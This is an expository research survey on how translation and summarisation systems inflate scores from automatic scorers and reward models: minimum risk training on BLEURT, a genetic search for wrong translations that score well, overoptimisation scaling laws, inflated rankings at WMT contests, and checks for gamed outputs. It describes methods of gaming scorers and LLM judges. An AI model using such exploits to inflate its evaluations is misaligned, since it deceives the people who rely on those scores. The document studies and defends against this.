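Training on BLEURT caused a collapse in translation from English into German and Chinese, but not from those languages into English. A tester who tried only translations into English would have missed this weakness. A tester who stopped too early could also have missed it, because before the collapse, training on BLEURT had also raised the scores from COMET and a similar trained scorer, UniTE.

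The hotel review probably came from the training data. The German–English texts included many hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the translation model to produce. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias. They did not confirm this explanation, and doing so would require retraining both models without the reviews.

They tried two remedies. The first mixed the ordinary training loss back in and worked best with 40 or 60 percent of the weight on minimum risk training. The second trained on BLEURT combined with either BERTScore or COMET, which restored the variety of the outputs to 11.55 bits. They judged both remedies by automatic scores, not human ratings.

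These remedies help a developer who wants good translations, but they don't repair BLEURT, and someone who wants only a high BLEURT score would not use them. Another defence is to combine scorers. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on re-ranking, later experiments found that using several reward models together reduces this kind of failure but does not eliminate it.

### Translations built to be wrong

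Minimum risk training produces bad translations only if they happen to score well. Jon and Bojar (2024), in *GAATME*, searched directly for bad translations that score well, using Czech sentences translated into English. Their genetic algorithm starts with a translation model's outputs. It repeatedly swaps parts between candidates, adds, removes or replaces words at random, and keeps the candidates that score well on the scorer under test. In most runs, candidates also receive a small penalty for scoring well on other scorers, which pushes the search towards translations with real errors.

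For two settings, Jon and Bojar checked 50 translations per scorer by hand for serious new errors, such as omissions, unrelated additions or badly scrambled word order. In the table, "no penalty" means that the search optimized only the target score, and "penalty" means that it also used the strongest penalty they tried. The score columns show averages over the test set. chrF is a scorer that counts shared runs of characters.

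| Scorer under test | Original score | Score, no penalty | Serious errors, no penalty (%) | Score, penalty | Serious errors, penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 64.1 | 84.8 | 78 | 79.9 | 100 |
| BLEU | 39.9 | 63.4 | 70 | 59.2 | 100 |
| BLEURT | 0.671 | 0.822 | 78 | 0.833 | 100 |
| COMET-20 | 0.434 | 0.803 | 22 | 0.716 | 96 |
| COMET-22 | 0.794 | 0.879 | 26 | 0.788 | 100 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.751 | 0.824 | 20 | 0.752 | 100 |
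| UniTE | 0.123 | 0.628 | 22 | 0.610 | 44 |

Even without the penalty, optimizing for chrF, BLEU or BLEURT added serious errors to at least 70 percent of the translations. The other four scorers did better, at 20 to 26 percent, but a sample of 50 is too small to rank those four.

With the penalty, every translation in the BLEURT sample contained a serious new error, yet the average BLEURT score was 0.833, above the original 0.671. A user ranking the two sets of translations by BLEURT would choose the wrong one.

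Jon and Bojar conclude that COMET-22 and UniTE are particularly robust. That is fair for single translations, since only 38 percent of COMET-22's sample under the strongest penalty had both a serious error and a higher score than before. The averages are less reassuring, because the flawed translations' COMET-22 average was only 0.006 below the original. With half the penalty, the average was 0.828, higher than the original, although BLEU had fallen from 39.9 to 12.3. Nobody rated those translations, but such a large fall suggests that most were bad.

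The search could also see the references, which many gamers cannot. Its results therefore count against a scorer only if the tester's requirement assumes that a gamer can see them too.

### How quality rises and falls with selection

Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted a formula to the rise and fall of quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every step would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define true quality and called it the gold model. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized against those. For best-of-$n$ selection, which is re-ranking with $n$ candidates, the average gold score followed

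$$Q(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $Q$ is the change in quality from the starting level. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the outputs from what the system would ordinarily write. It is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each one has become. For best-of-$n$ selection, the number of candidates determines it:

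$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The coefficient $a$ is the initial gain in quality per unit of $d$, and $b$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks with further selection. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so they could be used for more selection before quality fell.

For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, quality peaks where the slope $a - 2bd$ is zero, at $d = 1/0.6 = 1.67$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 43 candidates. The gain at the peak is $a^2/(4b) = 0.83$. Quality returns to its starting level when $a - bd$ is zero, at $d = 3.33$, which takes about 182,000 candidates.

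| Candidates, $n$ | $d$ | Quality above the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 182,000 | 3.33 | 0.00 |

The curve is so flat near its peak that doubling the number of candidates $n$ from 43 to 86 lowers quality by only 0.01. A tester should therefore multiply $n$ by at least four at each step, because smaller steps would change quality too little to measure.

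The formula is an empirical fit from 2022. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. But all of their experiments used models from the GPT-3 family and one kind of prompt. The values of $a$ and $b$ differ between scorers, so the peak at 43 applies only to this example.

Training with reinforcement learning followed a different curve, $d(a - b\ln d)$, on which quality returns to its starting level at 2.7 times the peak's $d$, compared with twice for selection. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than selection to produce the same gain or the same damage, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare pressure between the two methods. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, and did not improve quality at the same distance.

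### What later work has confirmed and revised

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the outputs. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data don't favour either formula.

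*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways quality can change as $n$ grows in best-of-$n$ selection. It can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In the paper's experiments, some small reward models conflicted with the gold model throughout, so it was best not to select at all. The 2022 formula with positive $a$ and $b$ covers only the case in which quality rises and then falls.

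They also offer a proof that quality has at most one turning point, which would make any fall after a rise permanent. The theorem is too broad as stated, because it allows true quality to depend on the score in almost any way. Let $u$ be a text's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let its true quality be $u - u^{10} + u^{100}$. Best-of-$n$ selection then has an average quality of

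$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+10} + \frac{n}{n+100}$$

This rises to 0.55 at $n = 4$, falls to 0.45 at $n = 26$ and climbs back to 0.58 at $n = 100$. The result does hold if quality itself has at most one turning point as the score rises. That is a reasonable guess for many scorers, but a tester can't assume it.

The most recent revision concerns training data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons withstood more pressure, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

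$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer. Under light pressure the divergence is the smaller term, so the gain grows in proportion to $d$, as in the 2022 curve. Once the divergence exceeds roughly $\ln M$, more pressure cannot improve the outputs and may make them worse. The formula limits the gain but does not describe the fall.

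Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons ($M$). The peak gain fitted $\sqrt{\ln M}$ far better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, though for their smallest scorer $\ln M$ did just as well. With the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit, increasing the comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 would raise the limit by only about 11 percent. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by actually training the text-writing model.

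All this work concerns reward models and language models trained on preferences. It includes no such curves fitted to COMET or BERTScore, so anyone testing those scorers has to measure the curve themselves.

### Cost and stopping rules

Re-ranking is the least demanding version of the test because it trains nothing. Minimum risk training is moderately demanding. The English–German model needed 163,000 ordinary training steps, then 5,750 minimum risk steps to reach its highest BLEURT score, although each of the later steps also generates and scores candidates. The genetic search scores up to 2,000 candidates in each of 150 generations, or up to 300,000 per sentence. Reinforcement learning is the most demanding. Stiennon and colleagues report about 320 GPU-days (days of running one graphics processor) for their largest summariser, and thousands of hours of human labelling for the training data.

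Human ratings can also be expensive if the fall in quality is small. Suppose two steps of the worked example produce texts for the same inputs, and the difference in rating per input has a standard deviation of 1. With a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the tester needs about 1,500 inputs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall from best of 43 to best of 256. About 200 are enough for the larger fall to best of 1,000. A limited rating budget is therefore better spent on a few widely spaced steps than on many close together.

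The tester should choose a stopping rule before starting. Jon and Bojar stopped after a fixed number of generations, and Chen and colleagues stopped when an attempt reached a target or ran out of tries. Most tests can sensibly continue until the budget runs out or quality has clearly fallen while the score has risen. Checking for a fall in quality at every step increases the chance of a false alarm, so the tester should confirm any fall by comparing the same two steps on new inputs.

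A stalled score is a poorer reason to stop training. In English–German, minimum risk training on COMET reached its highest score after 550 steps, but training on BLEURT took more than ten times as long to peak. A step limit based on the COMET run could have ended the BLEURT run while its translations still looked good.

Developers who want to use a scorer safely should instead stop increasing $n$ when true quality peaks. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method estimates this $n$ from a sample of texts with both scores and true ratings. The true ratings can come from people or a stronger judge. The estimate is only as good as those ratings, and developers should repeat the calibration when the system or the scorer changes.

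### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure shows only that this method did not find one from this starting system with this budget. Re-ranking is especially limited because it can choose only from texts the system already writes, and a very rare text is unlikely to be among the candidates. Training could make that same text common, so a scorer that shows no failures under re-ranking may still be unsafe as a training reward.

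The tester can check whether a search was strong enough by running it against a scorer with a known weakness, such as BLEU. If the search can't inflate BLEU scores either, its failure against the new scorer is little evidence that the new scorer is robust. If it inflates BLEU scores easily but can't raise the new scorer's scores without also improving the text, the result is worth reporting, along with the search budget and the number of languages and datasets.

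The tester can also miss a successful search if the trusted measure has the same weakness as the scorer. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that minimum risk training cannot reveal a defect that all of their scorers share. Even the 2022 gold model had this limit, since a text overrated by both reward models would have counted as an improvement.

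## Checking whether an inflated score carries over to other scorers

Researchers often try to guard against a scorer's weaknesses by reporting results from several scorers, or by tuning a system on one scorer and evaluating it on another. This works only if the other scorers don't reward the same errors. A tester can check this by optimizing against one scorer at a time and recording how the other scores change.

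### The transfer table

The results fit in a table with a row for each scorer that the tester optimized against or attacked, a column for each scorer used to evaluate the outputs, and a final column for human ratings. Each entry is the average change from the ordinary system's outputs on the same inputs. To put the columns on one scale, the tester divides each change by the standard deviation of that column's scores across the ordinary texts. An illustrative row might look like this:

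| Optimized against | Same scorer | Related learned scorer | Word-overlap scorer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scorer A | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |

The human column shows that people rated the new outputs slightly lower, so none of the 0.8 rise on scorer A reflects better text. The related scorer rose by 0.5, about 60 percent as much, although nobody optimized against it. A developer who used it as a check would wrongly take the rise as confirmation. The word-overlap scorer stayed flat, so it showed no false improvement, but it also missed the fall in quality. Without the human ratings, most readers would see that the two modern scorers rose and the old one did not, and would believe the modern ones.

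If people had rated the new outputs 0.4 higher, some of the rise on both learned scorers would be real. Subtracting 0.4 from 0.8 would not give the amount of inflation, because the same improvement can move one scorer further than another. A tester can allow for this by adding a row for an improvement made without using any scorer, such as a larger model, to show how far each column normally moves when the text gets better.

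The entries also need confidence intervals. If there are 100 inputs and the differences in human rating have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the human entry is 0.1. The −0.1 in the example could then easily be due to chance, but it would still make a large rise in quality unlikely.

### What makes inflation carry over

Inflation carries over when two scorers reward the same irrelevant feature. The simplest cause is a shared formula. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L both count matching words, so both score the scrambled sentence about the cat higher than a sound paraphrase. Learned scorers often share training ratings. BLEURT, COMET and MetricX were all trained on ratings collected at WMT, and if the raters were too generous to fluent mistranslations, all three scorers may overrate them too. Two scorers built on the same pretrained language model may also be insensitive to the same differences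 in meaning.

Inflated scores can carry over even between scorers from different companies if the scorers share a preference for length or style. For example, Xu and colleagues tested LLM judges from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both gave higher scores to most of the manipulated peer reviews.

An exploit carries over poorly when it depends on a detail of one scorer. A lone full stop gets a high BERTScore but zero from ROUGE. Jon and Bojar's search raised BLEURT's average even though it penalised translations that did well on other scorers, so BLEURT misses some errors that those scorers detect. Carry-over also depends on the amount of pressure. Yan and colleagues' training on BLEURT raised COMET scores too at first, before the system collapsed into universal translations. A tester should therefore fill in the table at more than one level of pressure.

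### One exploit or several

Inflation carries over from one scorer to another when the same feature of the text raises both scores. A system can also raise both scores without carry-over, by using a separate feature for each. Mu and Lim's useless summariser did well on both ROUGE and BERTScore because it joined two pieces of text, one made for each scorer.

To tell whether an output uses one exploit that carries over to several scorers or combines separate exploits, the tester can score each piece of the output on its own. If removing one piece lowers only ROUGE, and removing the other lowers only BERTScore, the exploits are separate. Each row of the transfer table should come from optimizing against one scorer, except that an output built for several scorers needs its own row.

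Keeping one scorer secret until the systems are final will help against someone who combines exploits, because they must know which scorers the evaluator will use. Secrecy doesn't prevent true transfer, where a gamer may inflate other scorers' results without intending to or even knowing those scorers are used.

### Filtering training data with a scorer

The most detailed evidence on unintended transfer comes from translation. Pombal and colleagues studied metric interference between tuning and evaluation in two common settings. They expected less interference when a scorer only filters the training data than when it directly chooses the outputs.

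The filtering experiment trained Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, on 80,000 sentence pairs chosen from a pool of 10 million. One version used a random sample. The others used the pairs ranked highest by COMETKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX, the last two in their reference-free modes. The selections had almost no sentence pairs in common.

On English–Chinese, the system trained on data selected by xCOMET got the best xCOMET score, and the one trained on MetricX's selection got the best MetricX score. This held even for the reference-based versions of those scorers, which were not used in the filtering. But the advantage was small. The reference-based xCOMET score was 70.2 with random data, 74.9 with MetricX's selection and 75.3 with xCOMET's own.

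The other three translation directions in the paper's appendix give weaker support to the idea that scorers favour systems trained on their own selections. In those directions, the system trained on COMETKiwi's selection scored best in 26 of 27 comparisons, including most of those made with xCOMET and MetricX. The evidence for this favouritism therefore comes mostly from one language pair.

On English–German, however, training on data selected by xCOMET raised the reference-based xCOMET score by 2.6 points compared with training on random data, while COMET fell by 3.9 and chrF by 11.1. Scores from both versions of xCOMET rose, so using the reference-based version as an independent check would have hidden a probable failure.

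### Choosing outputs with a scorer

The stronger effect came from minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a form of re-ranking that needs no reference. The system generates a set $C$ of candidate translations and treats the other candidates as stand-ins for a reference. It keeps the candidate that agrees with them best on average:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h\in C}\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h'\in C} M(x, h, h')$$

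Here $x$ is the source text and $M$ is the scorer. Pombal and colleagues generated 20 candidate translations of each text with Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model. Their baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable word at each step.

The table shows changes from that baseline for English–Chinese, in each scorer's own points. The sign for MetricX is reversed so that a positive change always means a better score. The top row, which involves no interference, compares greedy outputs from the 70-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2 with those from the smaller version.

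| Change made | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | +0.43 | +0.57 | +0.10 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.46 | +0.04 |
| Selection by COMET | −3.48 | −4.25 | +1.16 | −0.34 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.10 |
| Selection by BLEURT | −4.32 | −5.32 | −0.16 | +1.44 | +0.42 | +0.34 | +0.11 |
| Selection by chrF | +0.22 | −0.49 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.51 | −0.02 |

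Using COMET to choose among 20 candidates raised the COMET score more than eleven times as much as using a model ten times the size. In ordinary comparisons, a lead of more than one COMET point means people would prefer the leading system more than 90 percent of the time, but Pombal and colleagues say this rule probably overestimates human preference when COMET chose the outputs.

COMETKiwi was not used for selection, but its score still rose by 0.72, about 60 percent as much as COMET's. With 50 candidates, the rise grew to 1.50 for COMET and 0.96 for COMETKiwi, so the effect on the related scorer increased with selection pressure.

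When either BLEURT or COMET was used for selection on English–Chinese, one score rose and the other fell. In the other three translation directions, the scores from every pair of learned scorers rose or fell together. On English–German, for example, selection by BLEURT raised COMET by 0.30, and selection by COMET raised BLEURT by 0.99.

LLM judges behaved similarly in a small Chinese–English test. Selection by Prometheus 2, an open model trained to act as a judge, raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06. It also slightly raised the score from InstructScore, another such model, but lowered the COMET score by 0.80. Selection by COMET, however, slightly raised both judges' scores. Transfer can therefore run in only one direction, so a tester needs to fill in a row for each scorer.

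### How the scores became distorted

The averages come from very different changes in individual texts. Between the two sizes of Tower-v2, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70 percent of texts. After selection by COMET, they did so for about 63 percent, and for roughly a third of the texts COMET rose while chrF fell. Selection by BLEURT had a similar but weaker effect on the relation between COMET and chrF, even though it did not use COMET.

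Pombal and colleagues attribute this to the high correlation between COMET and BLEURT, which was 0.75 across translations of the same English–Chinese text. I doubt that ordinary correlations explain much. COMET correlated at 0.67 with chrF and at only 0.56 with COMETKiwi, yet selecting translations by COMET lowered chrF and raised COMETKiwi. Two scorers can correlate because both recognise good translations, so finding out whether they also overrate the same bad ones requires optimizing against one of them.

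The experiment also includes no human ratings. A fall in chrF may only mean that a translation uses different but equally good words, and earlier human evaluations cited in the paper found that MBR decoding with learned scorers improves translations. Some of the rise in COMETKiwi scores may therefore reflect better translations.

Human ratings provide evidence of inflation in COMET's own scores. In the 2024 WMT contest, a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET for MBR decoding came first in every language pair by automatic scores, but not by human ratings. Pombal and colleagues compared its English–Chinese translations with those of other systems and found that the differences in COMET scores were inflated relative to the differences in human ratings. They used GPT-4, which people had rated best for that pair, as the comparison without interference. The paper has no matching human comparison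 for the related scorers that nobody had optimized, so the distortion is well established, but how much of it is inflation is unknown.

### Correcting the score with MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues designed MintAdjust to correct an inflated score without human ratings. They collect translations from a system that used no scorer and score each one with COMET and several other scorers. They then train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other scores. For a tuned system, MintAdjust replaces the actual COMET score with the predicted one.

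Suppose ordinary translations with a certain combination of xCOMET, MetricX, COMETKiwi and chrF scores usually score 0.85 on COMET. If a tuned translation has the same combination but a COMET score of 0.88, the correction replaces 0.88 with the predicted 0.85. If selection by COMET has also raised the other scores, the prediction will be too high, so the correction can remove only the part of the inflation that does not carry over to the other scorers.

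They tested the method on pairs of systems from the 2024 contest, with Tower-v2 with COMET selection as one system in each pair. The table shows soft pairwise accuracy, averaged over 11 language pairs. The right-hand column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. AutoRank is the combination of scorers that the contest organisers used for their preliminary ranking, rebuilt here without COMET.

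| Scorer | All comparisons | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| AutoRank | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| COMET, the scorer used for selection | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust ties with uncorrected COMET on all comparisons, with a lead of 0.0001, and leads by 0.007 on the strong systems. It beat COMET in seven of the eleven language pairs, but a drop from 0.81 to 0.72 on English–Ukrainian cancelled out the gains. A version that used only reference-based scorers reached 0.866, but it was the best of 18 variants tried on the same contest data, so the result should be confirmed on another contest before anyone relies on it.

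Switching from COMET to COMETKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX did not improve the ranking of a system that COMET had helped to tune. The detailed figures for the strong systems suggest why. On Japanese–Chinese, those three scorers each had an accuracy of 0.212, while chrF, which mostly agreed with the human raters, had 0.788. Each comparison is scored as one minus the gap between the scorer's p-value and the human raters' p-value. Because the two accuracies add up to 1, they imply that the three learned scorers put Tower ahead with near certainty and chrF put it behind with near certainty.

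On English–Czech, the scorers disagreed in the same way, but human judgments matched the learned scorers, which had an accuracy of 0.996, compared with 0.019 for chrF. Three learned scorers agreed with each other on both language pairs but were right on only one, and no one could have told which from the scores alone.

### A field case: the 2025 translation contest

The 2025 WMT contest repeated the comparison with many more systems. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic scores might favour systems that re-rank their outputs. AutoRank now combined five scorers: xCOMET, MetricX, COMETKiwi, and two LLM judges based on GPT-4.1 and Command A. The organisers used only a version of chrF for Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two languages with the least data.

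The final ranking came from professional and other experienced raters and replaced the automatic one. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 16 language pairs. The table shows some of the largest changes in rank. It gives each system's place by AutoRank among the rated systems and its rank by human rating. The human ranks count the human translation as a competitor, and they are ranges because some differences between systems were not significant.

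| Language pair | System | Known use of a scorer | Place by AutoRank | Rank by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | training reward | 1 | 8–12 |
| English–Japanese | In2x | re-ranking | 2 | 9–16 |
| English–Japanese | Mistral-Medium | none known | 10 | 2–5 |
| English–Chinese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | training reward | 1 | 2–4 |
| English–Chinese | Algharb | re-ranking | 4 | 1 |
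| English–Chinese | Claude 4 | none known | 12 | 2–5 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | training reward | 1 | 11–16 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Wenyiil | re-ranking | 2 | 15–18 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | none known | 10 | 2 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, ranked first by AutoRank in 15 of the 16 pairs. Human evaluators placed it in the top group in only two of those, English–Italian and English–Korean. In eleven others, the top of its human rank range was between second and sixth. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first by AutoRank only for Bhojpuri, but human evaluators placed it in the top group in 14 pairs.

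The organisers suggest that the gap may have arisen because Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained with a larger version of xCOMET and an LLM judge based on DeepSeek-V3 as rewards. AutoRank contained a smaller xCOMET and the same kind of judge built on different models. If they are right, the inflation carried over from the scorers used in training to similar ones in AutoRank. The warning about re-ranking had been slightly inaccurate, because the system that gained most had used scorers in training. Algharb, which did re-rank, rose to first place for English–Chinese.

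The English–Czech scores show where the preliminary ranking went wrong.

| System | xCOMET | COMETKiwi | GPT-4.1 as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 0.633 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 0.658 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.565 | 0.628 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Yolu | 0.582 | 0.651 | 78.6 | 75.6 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 0.643 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

Laniqo, which used re-ranking, had the second-highest xCOMET score but was near the bottom of the human ranking. The GPT-4.1 judge put these five systems in the same order as people did, while xCOMET and COMETKiwi did not. However, the judge gave GPT-4.1's own translations the second-highest score, and people ranked them joint seventh. Still, a table with a separate column for each scorer would have shown readers that the scorers' rankings differed, which the single AutoRank figure hid.

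### Other explanations for the changes in rank

A system can rank lower with human raters than with automatic scorers without having gamed those scorers. The largest fall, in Egyptian Arabic, probably has a different cause. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and the instructions told raters to give a translation in the wrong language zero. Shy-hunyuan-MT averaged 3.2 out of 100, which is far too low to be explained by a slightly inflated automatic score. In Maasai, Shy-hunyuan-MT fell from first by chrF alone to sixth by human rating, although its known training rewards did not include chrF.

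Human ratings are also noisy. Scores from raters who judged the same English–Japanese translations had a correlation of only 0.28. When a researcher re-rated 40 documents in Serbian, Shy-hunyuan-MT came out 3 points ahead of GPT-4.1. The official ratings of the same documents had put it 7.4 points behind. People also rated only half of the test texts, chosen because the systems' translations of them differed most. The organisers point out that these scorers were mostly validated on single sentences, while the contest scored whole paragraphs.

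A fairer test compares two versions of one system. The contest nearly provides this, because the organisers ran the plain Command A model and a participant entered CommandA-WMT, a tuned version that also used MBR decoding. People rated both in eight language pairs. The tuned version had the better AutoRank in all eight. People rated the tuned version clearly higher in three, by as much as 6.2 points on English–Czech, and the plain one clearly higher in two, Czech–German and Egyptian Arabic. In the other three, the two versions' rank ranges overlap.

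The tuned version also differed in its training and its use of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of re-ranking. The comparison is still evidence that these methods do more than inflate scores. The tuning seems to have brought real improvements in some languages, though AutoRank overstated how consistent they were.

The same holds for Shy-hunyuan-MT. People judged it the best of the small, openly licensed systems in ten language pairs, which it could not have achieved through inflated scores alone. I think the training reward explains part of its lead in the automatic ranking, since the three trained scorers favoured it most, but we can't determine from the contest how much.

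### The 2026 contest

The organisers have since stopped using automatic scores to decide which translations people will read. In March, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every submitted system, though WMT says it may leave out obviously bad outliers.

As of early October 2026, no official WMT26 human ranking could be found. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026), a paper from August, lists the findings as still to appear, and the WMT conference is on 28 and 29 October. Participants have begun to publish their own accounts. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports that a re-ranking method based on direct comparisons between candidates agrees with human judgments much better than standard methods do. The official results will be a better test of that claim.

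*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports how another participant's scorer ranked the 2026 systems. Machine translations that people had corrected got the best average rank, 1.3, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected translations may be better, or the scorer may favour machine-like wording. The paper leaves this question to the official human evaluation.

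The question matters more this year because WMT is using corrected or automatically selected machine translations as references. A scorer that uses these references may favour systems similar to the ones that produced them. If a learned scorer helped select the references, even a word-overlap scorer that uses them is not fully independent of that learned scorer.

### What agreement among scorers can establish

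If several scorers agree that a system has improved, the result is unlikely to come from a quirk that only one of them has. It can still come from an error they share. Suppose $k$ scorers have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With five scorers and an illustrative correlation $\rho$ of 0.6 between their errors, the variance of their average error is 0.68$\sigma^2$, about what one and a half independent scorers would give. Adding more scorers of the same kind cannot reduce it below 0.6$\sigma^2$. The relevant $\rho$ is the correlation on optimized texts, which is likely to be higher than on ordinary texts if the scorers share a weakness.

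Disagreement between scorers is often more informative than agreement. If one scorer's results rise and another's fall, at least one is wrong about the change, and the tester knows which texts to show to people. The word-overlap scorers were useful for this in translation, although their own scores were inaccurate.

A held-out scorer must have played no part in training the system or in filtering or selecting its outputs, which outsiders can check only if developers disclose what they used. To be independent enough, it should also differ from the scorer the system was tuned against in its training ratings, base model and general method. It should also pass a direct test in which the tester optimizes a system against that other scorer. The held-out scores should rise only if human ratings rise too. The result applies only to the languages and amount of optimization tested, so a developer who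 selects from thousands of candidates can't rely on a test that selected from 20.

The held-out scorer must also be accurate. Of the scorers tried in the 2024 comparison, chrF was the least related to COMET but also by far the worst at ranking the tuned system. If no scorer is both accurate and unrelated, the tester needs human ratings for at least a sample of the outputs.

A scorer can also lose its independence once developers know it will check their work. The WMT organisers included LLM judges in AutoRank partly to reduce the bias towards systems that re-rank, but Kocmi and colleagues found that some participants had used the same judging method as a training reward.

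## Screening submitted outputs for inflated scores

Contest organisers and examiners usually receive finished texts and can't tell how the authors produced them, but they can still check the texts for signs of gaming. A short program can find some of these signs in seconds, while others require a person to read the outputs.

A failed check is a reason to look more closely at a submission, not to reject it. Before relying on a check, organisers should run it on the human-written references and on outputs from systems they already trust. If it flags many of those, its threshold is too strict.

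Even a weak check can reveal that a system's outputs are gamed, because organisers have hundreds of them to examine. Suppose a check flags 1 percent of ordinary outputs and 60 percent of gamed ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it would flag about 10 if none were gamed and about 40 if 5 percent were, which is far too many to blame on chance. But a system with an unusual style could also get 40 flags without any gaming, so someone has to read the flagged texts.

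The table lists the checks from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Honest systems it may flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Constant answers | Stock text reworded each time | Systems that answer yes-or-no questions or often decline to answer |
| Odd characters | Strings of symbols, the wrong script | Fragments made of ordinary words | Systems that write code, formulas or tables |
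| Length | Empty or padded outputs | Gamed text of normal length | Very brief or very thorough systems |
| Grammar | Broken or shuffled sentences | Fluent nonsense, false statements | Systems that write in dialect or note form |
| Relevance to the input | Swapped outputs, stock answers | Text copied from the input | Systems that paraphrase freely or ask for clarification |
| Disagreement between scorers | Exploits that work on one scorer | Exploits that work on all of them | Systems with good but unusual wording |
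| Human reading | Anything the reader recognises | Subtle errors, rare gamed outputs | Systems whose style the reader dislikes |

### Duplicates, odd characters and length

Counting identical outputs immediately exposes a system that gives the same answer to every input. It would also have exposed the translation model that Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT, since two nearly identical sentences made up more than a third of its output. Attaching the same score-inflating passage to different real answers, as Zheng and colleagues did, avoids exact duplicates, so organisers should also look for long runs of words that recur across many outputs but not in the inputs or references.

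Mu and Lim suggest checking for a series of characters that are neither letters nor digits. This would catch their useless summariser as submitted, but they could leave out the symbols. The remaining fragments would keep their ROUGE scores, because ROUGE ignores such characters. For the article about Kevin Pietersen, BERTScore would fall only from 87.00 to 85.95, which is still above the 85.56 of the real summary by SimCLS.

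The check must recognise letters in every script, or it will flag all Chinese and Arabic text. Checking for the expected script takes just as little computation, and would have caught the Serbian translations in Latin letters that got through the automatic filter at WMT in 2025.

Output length alone is rarely enough to identify an inflated score. On Arena-Hard-Auto, Zheng and colleagues' constant answers were about 200 tokens long, while the best real system averaged 662, but an honest system that writes concisely could also average 200.

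### Grammar and fluency

Mu and Lim tried two grammar checks on summaries of 100 articles. The first parses the summary and the reference to find grammatical relations, such as which noun is the subject of which verb, and calculates an F-score from the relations that the two texts share. The second uses a program that corrects grammatical errors. Mu and Lim don't define the unit of its result, but a lower figure presumably means that the text needed less correction.

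| System | Parse score (higher is better) | Grammar correction (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 0.131 | 1.73 |
| Bottom-Up | 0.145 | 1.88 |
| PNBERT | 0.179 | 2.15 |
| T5 | 0.198 | 1.59 |
| BART | 0.170 | 2.07 |
| SimCLS | 0.202 | 2.17 |
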